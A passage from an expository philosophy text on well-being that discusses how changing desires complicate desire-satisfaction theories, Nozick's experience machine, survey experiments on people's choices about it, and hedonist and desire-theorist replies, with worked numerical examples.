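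### When the choice changes the desires

Some choices change what the chooser wants. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist describes someone who is thinking of getting married. She will prefer being single if she marries, and being married if she doesn't. Bykvist concludes that she should compare only how she would feel about marriage if married and how she would feel about single life if single. If these attitudes have strengths of 6 and 4, she should marry, even though she will then wish she hadn't.

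In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist warns that ignoring this lesson can lead to incoherence. Suppose that, if the woman marries, she will favour married life (+2) but favour single life even more (+4). If she stays single, she will dislike single life (−2) but dislike the thought of marriage even more (−4). She prefers single life either way, so it seems better for her. But she would like being married and dislike being single, so marriage seems good for her and single life bad. Single life would then be better for her than marriage, even though single life is bad for her and marriage is good.

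Pettigrew takes a different approach, which gives some weight to every self. He knows the problem at first hand, having spent over a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child, which might well change what he values. He proposes that a person should choose as if on behalf of a group made up of her past, present and future selves. The value of an outcome is a weighted average of the values these selves give it:

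U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here each u is the value of the outcome for one self, and the weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1. When a person is unsure what will happen, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or join the police. At present she likes to make her own decisions, so conservation would suit her better. But police work would teach her to value conformity, and her later self would then like police work slightly more than her present self likes conservation. Suppose that conservation is worth 8 to her now and would still be worth 8 later, while police work is worth 3 to her now and would be worth 9 later. Let *a* be the weight of her present self and 1 − *a* the weight of her later self. Conservation comes to 8 whatever the weights are. Police work comes to

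3*a* + 9(1 − *a*) = 9 − 6*a*,

which is more than 8 only if *a* is less than 1/6. So she should join the police only if she gives at least five sixths of the weight to a self who doesn't exist yet.

The average gives a definite answer once the weights are fixed, but nothing in the desire theory fixes them. Moreno notes that Pettigrew thinks the weights depend partly on how far a person identifies with the values she has at other times. This may be sensible advice about how to choose, but it looks less plausible as an account of what is *good* for Aneri. How well her life goes at fifty shouldn't depend on how much she identified, at twenty-five, with her fifty-year-old self. Pettigrew can accept this because he is offering a theory of rational choice, but a desire theorist who uses his average to measure well-being has to explain why well-being would depend on such identification.

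Pettigrew also concedes that the answer can depend on how finely a person describes the outcomes. "Becoming a parent" covers many possibilities, and the value each self gives it depends on how likely she thinks each possibility is. Averaging these values may give a different result from considering each possibility separately. He therefore requires a description detailed enough to include everything that any of her selves, past, present or possible, will ever care about. This removes the ambiguity in principle, though hardly anyone could produce such a description.

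### Comparing strengths across time

All these sums assume that a strength of 5 at thirty means the same as a strength of 5 at sixty. The usual way of measuring desires, by choices between gambles, doesn't show this. We assign one number to a person's worst outcome and a higher one to her best, say 0 and 100, and her choices fix where everything else falls in between. But the two end numbers are arbitrary, and a scale from 0 to 1,000 would fit her choices equally well.

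As Parfit noted, the choice of unit doesn't matter when we measure only one set of desires. With two selves, however, we can multiply one self's numbers and leave the other's unchanged. If we double the later strength in the birthday case, the wish for easy listening is worth 20 × 10 = 200 and outweighs the wish for rock, which is still worth 150. The man's choices at each age are consistent with both sets of numbers, so we can't use them to determine which is right.

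Pettigrew examines several ways to compare a person's different selves on one scale. Harsanyi's method for comparing people is to imagine being each of them and ask whose position one would prefer. Someone could try this with her own future selves. But she often can't imagine what she will be like after the choices that most need this comparison, such as the choice to become a parent. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we cannot know this beforehand.

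Another method sets every self's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. Pettigrew objects that a person could then raise the value of other outcomes by imagining a new worst one. Suppose a lemon ice cream lies halfway between the worst and best things he can think of, at 0.5. If he then imagines something so terrible that the scale doubles in length, the ice cream moves up to 0.75, but it is hard to believe that his desire for it has become stronger.

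A third method looks for things that a person values equally before and after the change. If joining the police hasn't changed how much Aneri likes chocolate or vanilla ice cream, the difference it makes to her to have chocolate instead of vanilla may stay the same. She still values the whole outcome in which she eats chocolate more than she used to, because once she is in the police and enjoys the work, that outcome also includes a job she likes. Pettigrew thinks that a comparison of this kind can succeed where the other methods fail. A constant difference fixes the unit of the scale but not the zero. The zero matters for Aneri because each job would produce a different later self. Bykvist's scale, on which zero means indifference, would supply one.

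But Aneri can't tell from her choices whether the difference has stayed the same, because she would make the same choices if all her desires had become twice as strong. She has to rely on memory, on how strongly she feels, or on what seems plausible. Pettigrew accepts that the strength of a desire is a real feature of the mind which choices measure imperfectly, as a thermometer can misread a temperature. A desire theorist who wants to add up well-being over a whole life should accept this too. That means giving up some of what attracted economists to the theory, since choices alone cannot measure how well a life goes.

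### What there is to maximise

If the strengths of desires can be compared across time, several of these rules give a definite goal. The rules differ on the main cases as follows, assuming that the wish for rock was conditional on the person still having it and the burial wish was not.

| What counts | Birthday music | Skydiving, with calm later regret | Burial wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every desire, for as long as it lasts | Rock | Jump | Counts |
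| Every desire except lost conditional ones | Easy listening | Jump | Counts |
| Desires about the present or the past | Easy listening | Jump | Doesn't count |
| Desires about the present only | Easy listening | Don't jump | Doesn't count |

Pettigrew's average could agree with any of the verdicts on the music and the jump, depending on the weights.

Hare's rule, in the last row, seems the best choice for someone who wants a definite goal. Using it, she adds up how far she has what she wants at each time in her life, weighted by how strongly she wants it then. Brandt was therefore wrong to think that changing desires leave the theory with nothing to maximise. The rule also resolves the earlier question about Ana, who wanted readers at thirty and got them at sixty. The readers do her no good at sixty if she no longer cares, and the years when she wanted them but had none still count against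 her.

The drawback is that the rule gives her plans no independent weight. If Ana cares more about finishing a great novel than about enjoying the years she spends on it, the rule counts her desires about each year while she is living it but leaves out her desire about how the whole should turn out. One can include that desire, as Bykvist does, but must then decide how much it counts relative to an ordinary day's satisfactions. The rule also treats satisfying the desires she has as no better or worse than replacing them with others that are equally strong and equally well satisfied.

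## The experience machine

Ana wants readers for her novel. She could get them, stop wanting them, or have a machine give her the experience of having them, with letters from strangers and a full hall at a festival, while nobody has opened the book. According to hedonism, the machine should be just as good for her as real success if it feels the same. Many philosophers find that unbelievable, and many of those who reject hedonism for this reason accept some form of the desire theory instead.

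### Nozick's thought experiment

Robert Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while she is floating in a tank with electrodes on her brain. She chooses her experiences in advance and comes out briefly every two years to choose more.

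In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick removed some distractions from the thought experiment. The person now enters the machine for the rest of her life and forgets that she did, so she is never disappointed by the thought that her pleasures come from a machine. She doesn't need to stay out to help other people, because friendly beings from another galaxy provide machines for everyone.

Nozick expected most people to refuse, and he gave several reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly, and Nozick called getting in "a kind of suicide". People also want contact with reality. They want their beliefs and emotions to be about the actual world, and they want to explore it, change it and share it with others. Nozick found it distressing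 that a person in the machine is alone in her illusion. He didn't think fear of getting in could explain the refusal, since a few moments of distress are nothing compared with a lifetime of bliss.

### The argument against hedonism

We can ask whether a person *would* get into the machine, whether she *should*, or whether life inside would be *worse for her*. These questions can have different answers. A father might refuse because his children need him, and he might be right to, even if he would be better off inside. Hedonism about well-being is a claim only about what is better or worse for him.

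Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, therefore states the argument entirely in terms of well-being:

1. Getting into the machine would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, getting into the machine would be best for her.
3. So hedonism is false.

On Bramble's reading, Nozick expects readers to find the first premise obvious and doesn't argue for it, and his question about what they would choose is meant only to make the case vivid. Fred Feldman doubts that this was Nozick's argument, because in the 1974 passage Nozick never mentions well-being and discusses only what matters to us and what we would choose. But in 1989 Nozick said that, if only feelings mattered, a life plugged into the machine would be the best life or tie for the best.

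Other philosophers treat people's refusal as evidence. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out a careful version of this argument, which Dan Weijers had developed with Vanessa Schouten. Slightly simplified, it is:

1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. The great majority of reasonable people still prefer reality, even when they ignore their responsibilities to others.
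3. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of why it matters to them is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, only pleasure is good for people in itself.
6. So it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

The step from "this matters to people" to "this is good for them" needs the most defence. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, points out that "matters" is ambiguous. If it matters to someone whether it rains today, she probably just has hopes that depend on the weather. He imagines a world where tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everyone want to smoke for its own sake, more than they want anything else. They don't enjoy smoking, but they all refuse the cure. It is hard to believe that smoking is good for these people,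 so even an intrinsic desire that almost everyone has doesn't prove that its object is good for them.

However, the argument from the best explanation doesn't need proof. In Silverstein's world, the chemical explains the desire, so we don't have to suppose that smoking is valuable. The argument against hedonism is weakened only if something similar explains why people want contact with reality.

One could close the gap by assuming the desire theory, but a hedonist has no reason to accept that theory. Nozick rejected this argument, writing in 1989 that "the connection to actuality is important whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. As Bramble notes, he meant the machine to be a problem for the desire theory too. Desire theorists usually reply that the machine would be bad for most people because they want real friends and real achievements.

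### Reversing the choice

Philosophers had long assumed that almost everyone would refuse to enter an experience machine. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard published an experiment that reversed the question. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger tells you that your brain has been in an experience machine and your whole life so far has been a computer program, then asks whether you would like to leave.

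De Brigard asked groups of about 24 students to imagine that they were already in an experience machine and to choose whether to stay. Each group got a different description of real life outside it. When real life meant a maximum security prison, 87% preferred to stay. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% preferred to stay. When students learned only that real life was nothing like the life they knew, 59% preferred to stay.

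If most people cared about reality as much as Nozick thought, we would expect most of them to leave for Monaco, where life is both real and pleasant. De Brigard attributes the reluctance to leave to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. The same bias would explain why people who believe they are in reality want to stay there. This weakens the claim that people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, but it does not show that they would accept it.

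The experiment was small, and De Brigard didn't test Nozick's original scenario for comparison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* says that only 13% chose reality when the scenario was reversed, but that figure comes from the version in which reality was life in prison. Three of the 24 students given that version chose to leave the machine, and it is not very surprising that most preferred it to prison. Reversing the scenario also doesn't remove status quo bias, which now favours the machine.

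Basil Smith suggested in 2011 that a preference for the familiar need not be a bias. In a more varied sample from two countries, Smith found that 71% would stay in the machine if leaving meant starting a new life. Someone who leaves loses her friends and her home, and it is reasonable to want to keep them. The wish to keep them may well explain why people stay, but it gives Nozick's argument little support. The friends inside the machine aren't real, so anyone who stays for their sake cares more about familiar company than about reality.

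### Making the choice fairer

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to remove status quo bias instead of reversing it. He gave questionnaires to four classes of first-year students, two in philosophy and two in marketing, and each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) refused the machine. But about a third of those who refused ignored something the scenario stipulated, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing, a reason a hedonist could accept.

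In Weijers's preferred version, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Roughly 80 students had to say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring everyone else and assuming that the machine works perfectly. About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's version.

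Several changes contributed to this difference. Removing distracting details added about 16 percentage points to the share who chose the machine, asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality added another 12. In an earlier version of the survey, which described people in the machine as making their own decisions, 75 of 124 students chose the machine for Boris.

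These results seriously weaken the claim that a great majority prefer reality. They also make it harder to treat Bramble's first premise as obvious, because Weijers asked directly what was best for Boris. However, they leave open whether reality is good for people. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that someone who thinks pleasure and reality are both good for people could choose the machine for Boris because it offers so much more pleasure. A person whose real life was only lonely torment would probably be better off in a machine, even if contact with reality had considerable value. And about 45% of the students still chose reality for Boris, although he would enjoy it much less.

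Other people may play a more important role than Nozick realised. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 online respondents in the United States about a machine that each person enters alone, where they would meet enhanced versions of everyone they liked. He told them to ignore the effects on others, and 42% said they should accept. He then asked another 101 people to suppose that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. Of these, 68% said they should accept, although they would still meet only simulations.

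Weijers (2019) concludes in *There's No Place Like Home* that people matter more than reality, and that Nozick was wrong to give reality supreme importance. This seems right about reality in general, but it doesn't help hedonists much. Some of those who refused the first offer apparently preferred their real families to more enjoyable simulated ones. Unless they were still thinking of their duties, that is a preference for something besides pleasure. Nearly a third stayed out of the machine even when their families had gone.

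When Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill, the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. A pill is more familiar than a machine, but it also leaves a person in contact with the real world. So the pill version doesn't test whether people would give up reality for pleasure. If anything, the difference is what one would expect if people cared about staying in touch with the world.

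Some philosophers dismiss all these surveys because they think experts are better at thought experiments. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested this claim and found evidence against it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers' answers to different versions were only slightly more consistent than other people's. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others imagined the case incorrectly or ignored its stipulations. One philosopher answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son", which doesn't address the question. These results weaken the appeal to expert agreement, but they don't establish whether the experts are wrong about the machine.

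In 2021 Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine a future in which every sentient being is in a machine that produces constant pure pleasure but no simulated world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should try to achieve. But a future can be bad for reasons other than the well-being of those in it, so this result is weak evidence about hedonism. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still explains people's refusal to enter the experience machine by status quo bias and risk aversion, and adds that users of virtual environments such as Second Life find meaning in simulated experiences.

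### Two lives that feel the same

In most of these thought experiments, someone must choose between lives that differ in both pleasure and contact with reality. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, recommends removing the choice and the difference in pleasure. Suppose that two people, A and B, have exactly the same experiences from birth to death. A lives in reality. B lives in an experience machine, and nobody depends on him or cares about him. If A's life is better for A than B's life is for B, then hedonism is false, because they have exactly the same pleasures and pains.

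Neither person moves from one kind of life to another, so there is no status quo to prefer. Nobody has to trust the machine, since we already know how both lives go. Lin's argument also relies on a judgement about well-being, so Lin doesn't need to infer what is good for people from what they want.

Shelly Kagan's story of the deceived businessman has the same structure without the machine. He dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they have been pretending for their own gain. If his life is worse for him than a life that feels the same but contains real love and respect, hedonism is false.

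Rowland tested a similar comparison by changing the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy in reality and in the machine. Of 81 online respondents, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this result as nearly worthless because respondents couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that they had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Indifferent people would also have divided about evenly between the options. This is a good reply, but there is a more serious difficulty.

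Weijers and Nicholls call it the "freebie" problem. Suppose someone is 95% sure that hedonism is true, and that each life contains 100 units of pleasure. She thinks that, if hedonism is false, contact with reality is worth another 20. The expected value of the real life is

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 120 = 101,

compared with 100 for the machine. She should tell Boris to choose reality even though she is almost certain that it makes no difference. If the machine offered 110 units of pleasure, she should tell him to choose the machine. This is why Weijers and Nicholls want to make people give up some pleasure for reality, as Nozick did.

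They think Lin's argument has the same problem, but it seems less serious because Rowland asks what Boris should *choose*, whereas Lin asks which life is *better*. Someone may prefer a free lottery ticket to nothing without believing it will win. Likewise, the woman who is 95% sure of hedonism should say the two lives are probably equally good. If people say instead that A's life is better, they aren't just guarding against the chance that hedonism is false.

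We have other reasons to be cautious about Lin's comparison. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that we prefer the real life partly because it does some good in the world, which is a moral consideration. We could try to avoid this by imagining that A's life benefits no one else. Bramble finds the comparison less convincing than Nozick's original case. It seems much more plausible to him that two lives that feel the same are equally good than that it would be best for someone halfway through her life to get into the machine. Lin accepts that the experience machine doesn't decisively refute hedonism and claims only that it gives us some reason to reject it, which seems fair.

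### How hedonists explain the intuition

Hedonists sometimes say that people refuse the machine because they don't trust it. L. W. Sumner mentions power failures, sadistic operators and fundamentalist zealots who might overrun the building. Such fears are reasonable, and they explain some refusals. But Bramble reports that most people who consider the question think life in the machine would not be best for someone even if nothing went wrong. Silverstein, who defends hedonism, agrees that most of us would remain unwilling even if we could try the machine first.

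Status quo bias is harder to dismiss, because it could affect our judgements about well-being as well as our choices. If the machine seems alien or disgusting, we may find it hard to believe that anyone could be well off inside it. But status quo bias can't easily explain why Lin's A seems better off than B, since neither ever switches from one life to the other.

We may also be judging lives by the wrong standard. Silverstein points out that life in the machine may be ugly, or unworthy of a human being, and still be good for the person who lives it. James Griffin insists that he would prefer reality because it would make life better *for him*, but Silverstein doubts that anyone can so confidently separate judgements about what is good for them from judgements about what is ugly or unworthy.

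Silverstein's main reply explains why people who would be happier in the machine don't want to get in, using an account of how people learn to want things that he takes from Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. For example, someone takes up philosophy because she enjoys it. The enjoyment strengthens her desire until she wants to do it for its own sake, even on days when it makes her miserable. But people who aim only at their own happiness tend not to get it, so experience weakens that aim. Experience also teaches people that deception usually ends in suffering, and they come to want contact with reality for its own sake.

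If this is right, our desire for reality developed in a world where illusions usually make people unhappy. The machine is an exception, so our intuitions about it may be unreliable. Silverstein goes further and argues that, since all our desires lead back to happiness, the best explanation is that only happiness is good for us in itself.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein's account requires people to be motivated only by pleasure. This seems to misunderstand him, since he is explaining how people come to want other things for their own sake. Lin's objection is better. If we had our values because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, it wouldn't follow that our belief in the value of reproduction was more reliable than our other beliefs about value. Similarly, even if happiness produced all our desires, that wouldn't show that only happiness is good for us.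 Silverstein gives us a reason to trust our intuitions about the machine less, but not a reason to accept hedonism.

Roger Crisp, another hedonist, suggests that evolution may have given us attitudes that make a life of illusory achievements seem bad, whether or not it is bad. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who cared about accomplishment became better hunters and earned food and status.

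Bramble asks how such attitudes would make people feel that reality is good for *everyone*, rather than merely want it themselves. He himself finds it obvious that the machine wouldn't be best for a person, but he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. His hardest question for Crisp and Silverstein is which intuitions about well-being we can still trust. Evolution presumably gave us our fondness for pleasure too, and a hedonist can't reject every intuition with that origin.

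### Whether hedonism really favours the machine

The remaining option is to deny that hedonism recommends the machine. Feldman proposes a version of hedonism in which a pleasure is worth more if the person is pleased about something true. Ana's pleasure at having readers would then be worth less in the machine, where she has none. But Lin cites critics who doubt that this is really hedonism, and Feldman's version does make a pleasure's value depend on facts outside the pleasure.

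Bramble's own proposal stays closer to ordinary hedonism. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), he suggests that the machine might not be able to provide the full pleasures of love and friendship. People who don't love us tend to get small things wrong, such as when to be patient or what would cheer us up, and over the years we miss out on something even if we never notice. A machine without anyone who loved us might have the same defect. This fits Weijers's later surveys, where people's willingness to enter depended heavily on what their families had done.

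One objection is that Nozick stipulated a machine that *can* give someone the experience of loving and being loved. Bramble accepts that getting into such a machine would be best for a person. He thinks it seems otherwise only because we have no clear idea of how a machine could provide that experience.

To make it easier to imagine, Bramble describes a machine that calculates exactly how a person's life would have gone outside it and gives her those same experiences, including all the pleasures of love. He thinks she would be no worse off in the machine, though he admits that not everyone will agree. Most of Rowland's respondents probably wouldn't, since they preferred reality for Boris even when it made him no happier. But if they chose reality only as a precaution, they might agree with Bramble.

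## Whether the desire theory keeps people out of the machine

Desire theorists have a simple explanation of why life in the machine would be bad for most people. People want to climb mountains, and someone floating in a tank isn't climbing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting to write a great novel. This is different from wanting the *experience* of writing one, so the machine leaves the desire unsatisfied. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), the main reason people give for refusing the machine is also that they want to do things in the actual world, not just seem to do them.

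Outside the machine, Ana's total is still 8 − 6 − 5 = −3, since she has real friends but no readers and feels low. Inside she feels good, but her friends are simulations and nobody has read her book, so her total is −8 − 6 + 5 = −9. She is worse off inside, even though she enjoys every day more.

Heathwood says only that the objection from the machine doesn't apply to the desire theory as straightforwardly as it does to hedonism. This caution is justified because Ana's result depends on what she has outside the machine. To set aside moral duties, the Happier Lives Institute suggests imagining that you are the last person alive. On the desire theory, this would also change Ana's well-being, because she would have no friends. Her total outside would be −8 − 6 − 5 = −19, so she would be much better off in the machine at −9.

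The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a version of the machine whose users share a virtual world and can communicate in it. If Ana's friends joined her there and other users read her novel, she would have real friends and real readers, and her total would be 8 + 6 + 5 = +19. A mountaineer who wants to climb a real mountain would still not get to climb one. So on the desire theory, the machine is bad for people only insofar as it deprives them of things they want.

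Baber (2008) argues in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed* that people's refusal to enter the machine doesn't support the desire theory, because the thought experiment already assumes that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well. This seems right about arguments that start from what people would choose, but it is less convincing about Lin's comparison of two lives that feel the same, which doesn't involve a choice.

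### Wanting things to seem a certain way

In *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, Lowe and Stenberg (2017) argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for the desire theory. Their first argument is that the usual reply considers too few desires.

People want the world to be a certain way, as Ana does when she wants readers. They also want experiences, such as the taste of coffee or the end of a headache, and they want things to *seem* a certain way. A man who wants his wife to love him also wants it to seem to him that she does. The machine leaves many desires about the world unsatisfied, but it can satisfy every desire to have an experience or for things to seem a certain way. Lowe and Stenberg claim that these desires outnumber and outweigh the rest. If so, a desire theorist should recommend the machine.

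Suppose that Ana also wants to seem to have friends, with strength 5, and to seem to have readers, with strength 4.

| What Ana wants | Strength | Outside | In the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real friendships | 8 | +8 | −8 |
| Readers for her book | 6 | −6 | −6 |
| To feel good | 5 | −5 | +5 |
| To seem to have friends | 5 | +5 | +5 |
| To seem to have readers | 4 | −4 | +4 |
| **Total** | | **−2** | **0** |

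She is now slightly better off in the machine. The result changes only because she can seem to have readers there and can't outside. Her desire to seem to have friends makes no difference, because it is satisfied in both lives and adds 5 to each total. Her desire for real readers makes no difference either, because she has none in either life.

In general, let *M* be the combined strength of the desires that only the machine would satisfy, and *R* the combined strength of those that only real life would satisfy. Each desire in *M* goes from minus its strength to plus its strength when she enters, and each desire in *R* goes the other way, so

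change in total = 2(*M* − *R*).

For Ana, *M* is 5 + 4 = 9 and *R* is 8, so she gains 2.

So Lowe and Stenberg's claim about which desires outnumber and outweigh the others doesn't settle whether someone should enter the machine. Someone might have hundreds of desires for experiences, but those that real life already satisfies don't count in favour of the machine. A woman with good friends, work she is proud of and a cheerful temperament has a large *R* and a small *M*, so she should stay out. A lonely man whose projects have all failed has a small *R*, so he would lose very little by entering. A hedonist would have to recommend the machine to both if it felt better than their real lives.

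Ana is a harder case for the desire theory than the lonely man. The theory implies that he should enter the machine, which isn't obviously a problem. But Ana has real friends and wants them more than anything else on her list, and the theory implies that she would be better off giving them up.

### The two businessmen

A desire theorist might reply that Ana wants to seem to have readers only if she really has them. Her desire would then resemble Parfit's desires that are conditional on their own persistence, except that hers would be conditional on her really having readers. If she has none, the desire lapses, and satisfying it adds nothing to her well-being.

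If both of Ana's new desires are conditional in this way, her total outside is 8 − 6 − 5 + 5 = +2. Her total inside is −9 again, because she has no real friends or readers there. So she should stay out.

Lowe and Stenberg discuss this reply, and Kagan's deceived businessman, who wrongly believes that he is loved, helps to test it. We can compare him with a man who is just as unloved but knows it, rather than with a man who is loved. Many people would rather be the deceived man. If people wanted to seem loved only on condition that they were loved, the deceived man would apparently gain nothing from the deception.

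Lowe and Stenberg also consider an inverted businessman, whose family and colleagues love and respect him, although it seems to him that they don't. His life seems to be going badly too. Given the strengths of Ana's two desires about friends, the four possibilities compare as follows.

| | It seems to him that he is loved | It seems to him that he isn't |
|---|---|---|
| **He is loved** | 8 + 5 = +13 | Inverted businessman: 8 − 5 = +3 |
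| **He isn't loved** | Deceived businessman: −8 + 5 = −3 | −8 − 5 = −13 |

Someone who would rather be deceived than inverted presumably wants to seem loved more than to be loved. But the inverted businessman doesn't refute the idea that the desire to seem loved is conditional on being loved. He is loved, so his desire to seem loved is in force, and it is frustrated. The relevant comparison is between the deceived man and the man who knows the truth.

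The deceived businessman is happy, while the one who knows the truth is presumably miserable. Both want to feel good, and this alone could explain why being deceived seems better. To test whether seeming to be loved matters apart from pleasure, we should imagine two unloved men who are equally cheerful, one who believes he is loved and one who knows he isn't. It is far from clear that the deluded man is better off. So the comparison of the businessmen shows that people care about something besides the facts, but that may just be how they feel, not how things seem to them.

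### Whether people want reality more

Another reply is that most desires include a desire for reality. Someone who wants to climb a mountain wants to climb a real one. If this is right, the machine frustrates a great many desires, rather than a single desire for "contact with reality" that enough pleasures could easily outweigh.

This is true, but Ana's list already reflects it. She wants real friends and real readers, which is why she gets −8 and −6 in the machine. But the reply doesn't apply to all her desires. If a headache stops while she is in the tank, it has really stopped, and if she only wants to *seem* to have readers, she gets what she wants.

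A more promising reply is that desires about reality are stronger, even if there are fewer of them. Ana does want friends and readers more than she wants to seem to have them. This doesn't keep her out of the machine, but a slightly stronger desire for friends would. If its strength were 10 instead of 8, her total would be 0 outside and −2 inside. So whether the theory keeps people out depends largely on how strong their desires are.

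Lowe and Stenberg point out that people spend a lot of their free time on things like films, games and theme parks, which they seem to value mainly for the experience. These desires don't depend on what is experienced being real, since nobody wants to see the monster in a horror film only if the monster exists. This is good evidence that people want some experiences for their own sake.

It is much weaker evidence of how strong these desires are compared with desires about reality. Someone who watches a film after dinner with her family is adding the film to an evening that already includes them, not choosing it over them. Similarly, people spend more time choosing wine than choosing to breathe, but they don't want wine more than air. Much of leisure is also spent on gardens, choirs and old friends, where it does matter what is real.

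A better test would make people choose between reality and pleasure, as the experience machine does. In Weijers's surveys, most students refused Nozick's original machine, but a small majority chose the machine for Boris, who had already spent half his life in one. This suggests that many people want reality quite strongly, but that other things could outweigh it.

A quicker argument for staying out starts from Heathwood's suggestion that the strength of a desire depends on its place in a person's overall preferences. If so, a firm preference for reality seems to show that the desires on that side are stronger. But a person can prefer a life that contains less satisfaction for her, like the father who dies so that his sons can go to college. Ana might also refuse because she is afraid of the machine. Still, if she isn't afraid, sets aside everyone else's interests and continues to prefer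 reality, we should suspect that something is wrong with the list if the sum favours the machine.

### Counting the same desire twice

The most likely mistake is that the list counts some desires twice. Since only intrinsic desires count, we should ask why Ana wants to seem to have readers. If she wants letters from strangers and a full hall as signs that people have read her book, this desire derives from her desire for readers, which is already on the list with strength 6. If she wants them because they would cheer her up, it derives from her desire to feel good, which is on the list with strength 5. In either case we should leave out the 4 for seeming to have readers. Her total would then be +2 outside the machine and −4 inside, and she should stay out.

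Lowe and Stenberg's argument works only if people want their desires to seem satisfied, and want this for its own sake. Perhaps some people do. But it would take a lot of evidence to show that nearly every desire about the world comes with a second, independent desire for the first to seem satisfied.

Even if people do have a second desire, it may not be a desire for things to seem a certain way. A man who wants to be loved probably also wants to *know* that he is loved, and nobody can know something false. Suppose Ana wants to know that she has friends, with strength 5, and to know that she has readers, with strength 4. Outside the machine, her total is 8 − 6 − 5 + 5 − 4 = −2, the same as before. In the machine she knows neither, so her total is −8 − 6 + 5 − 5 − 4 = −18 instead of 0. Outside the machine, "I want to know that my friends love me" and "I want it to seem that my friends love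 me" usually lead to the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell which desire someone has. In the machine only the second would be satisfied, and "know" seems the more natural description of what most people want.

This is part of a wider problem about how to divide desires. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, imagines Gertrude, who turns eighty and forms a desire to live past seventy, then desires to live past sixty-five, sixty, fifty-five and so on. Each desire is already satisfied, so each raises her total on the summative version, but it is absurd to think that each makes her better off. Hemmerich uses the case to argue against any view on which gaining a satisfied desire is good for a person.

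The same trick could decide whether Ana should enter the machine. If we replaced her desire for a pleasant day with separate desires for a pleasant morning, afternoon and evening, each with strength 5, the machine would look much better. If we replaced her desire for friendship with a desire of strength 8 for each of her friends, it would look much worse. Hemmerich notes that we could give several desires for the *same* thing one net strength. But this doesn't solve the problem, because living past sixty and living past fifty-five are different things, and so are having readers and seeming to have them.

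A better approach is to measure how much difference each thing makes to the person, given everything else. We could ask Ana how strongly she prefers each of the four possibilities in the businessman table to the others. If she is indifferent between being deceived and knowing the truth when both would feel the same, then seeming to be loved has no weight of its own for her when she isn't loved, however many sentences we could write about what she wants. This fits Heathwood's way of measuring strength, although Ana would have to leave out whatever she prefers for other people's sake.

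The word "outnumber" causes a similar problem over time. In fifty years Ana will want about 18,000 breakfasts. If each of these desires has strength 1, and her desire for friends counts only once with strength 8, breakfast matters over two thousand times as much to her well-being as friendship. Heathwood suggests treating desires as occurring at instants or over very brief intervals. On this view, friendship counts for 8 at every moment when Ana wants it, and breakfast counts for 1 only while she wants breakfast. The large number of small desires people have for experiences then no longer matters much.

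A different way of adding up Ana's desires wouldn't keep her out of the machine. Hemmerich describes four ways to calculate well-being from a list of desires. If *A* is the total strength of the satisfied desires and *T* is the total strength of all desires, the four are, in their simplest forms:

- the satisfied strength alone, *A*
- the satisfied share, *A*/*T*
- satisfactions minus frustrations, 2*A* − *T*
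- frustrations alone, counted as negative, *A* − *T*

On the full list of five desires, *T* is 28 in both lives, while *A* is 13 outside and 14 inside. All four measures rise when *A* rises and *T* stays the same, so life inside the machine scores higher on all of them. The disagreement here is about which desires belong on the list. The choice of measure matters when people gain or lose desires, as in the objections that Jacob Barrett answers in defending the simple total.

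### Choosing between whole lives

Parfit's global version might avoid the problem. If the best life for Ana is the one she most wants to lead, she can compare life outside with life in the machine and say which she prefers, without counting her desires. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (Plant, 2025) argues that this version is the same theory as the popular view that well-being is satisfaction with one's life. It also argues that, unlike hedonism and other desire theories, this theory lets individuals decide what makes their lives go well.

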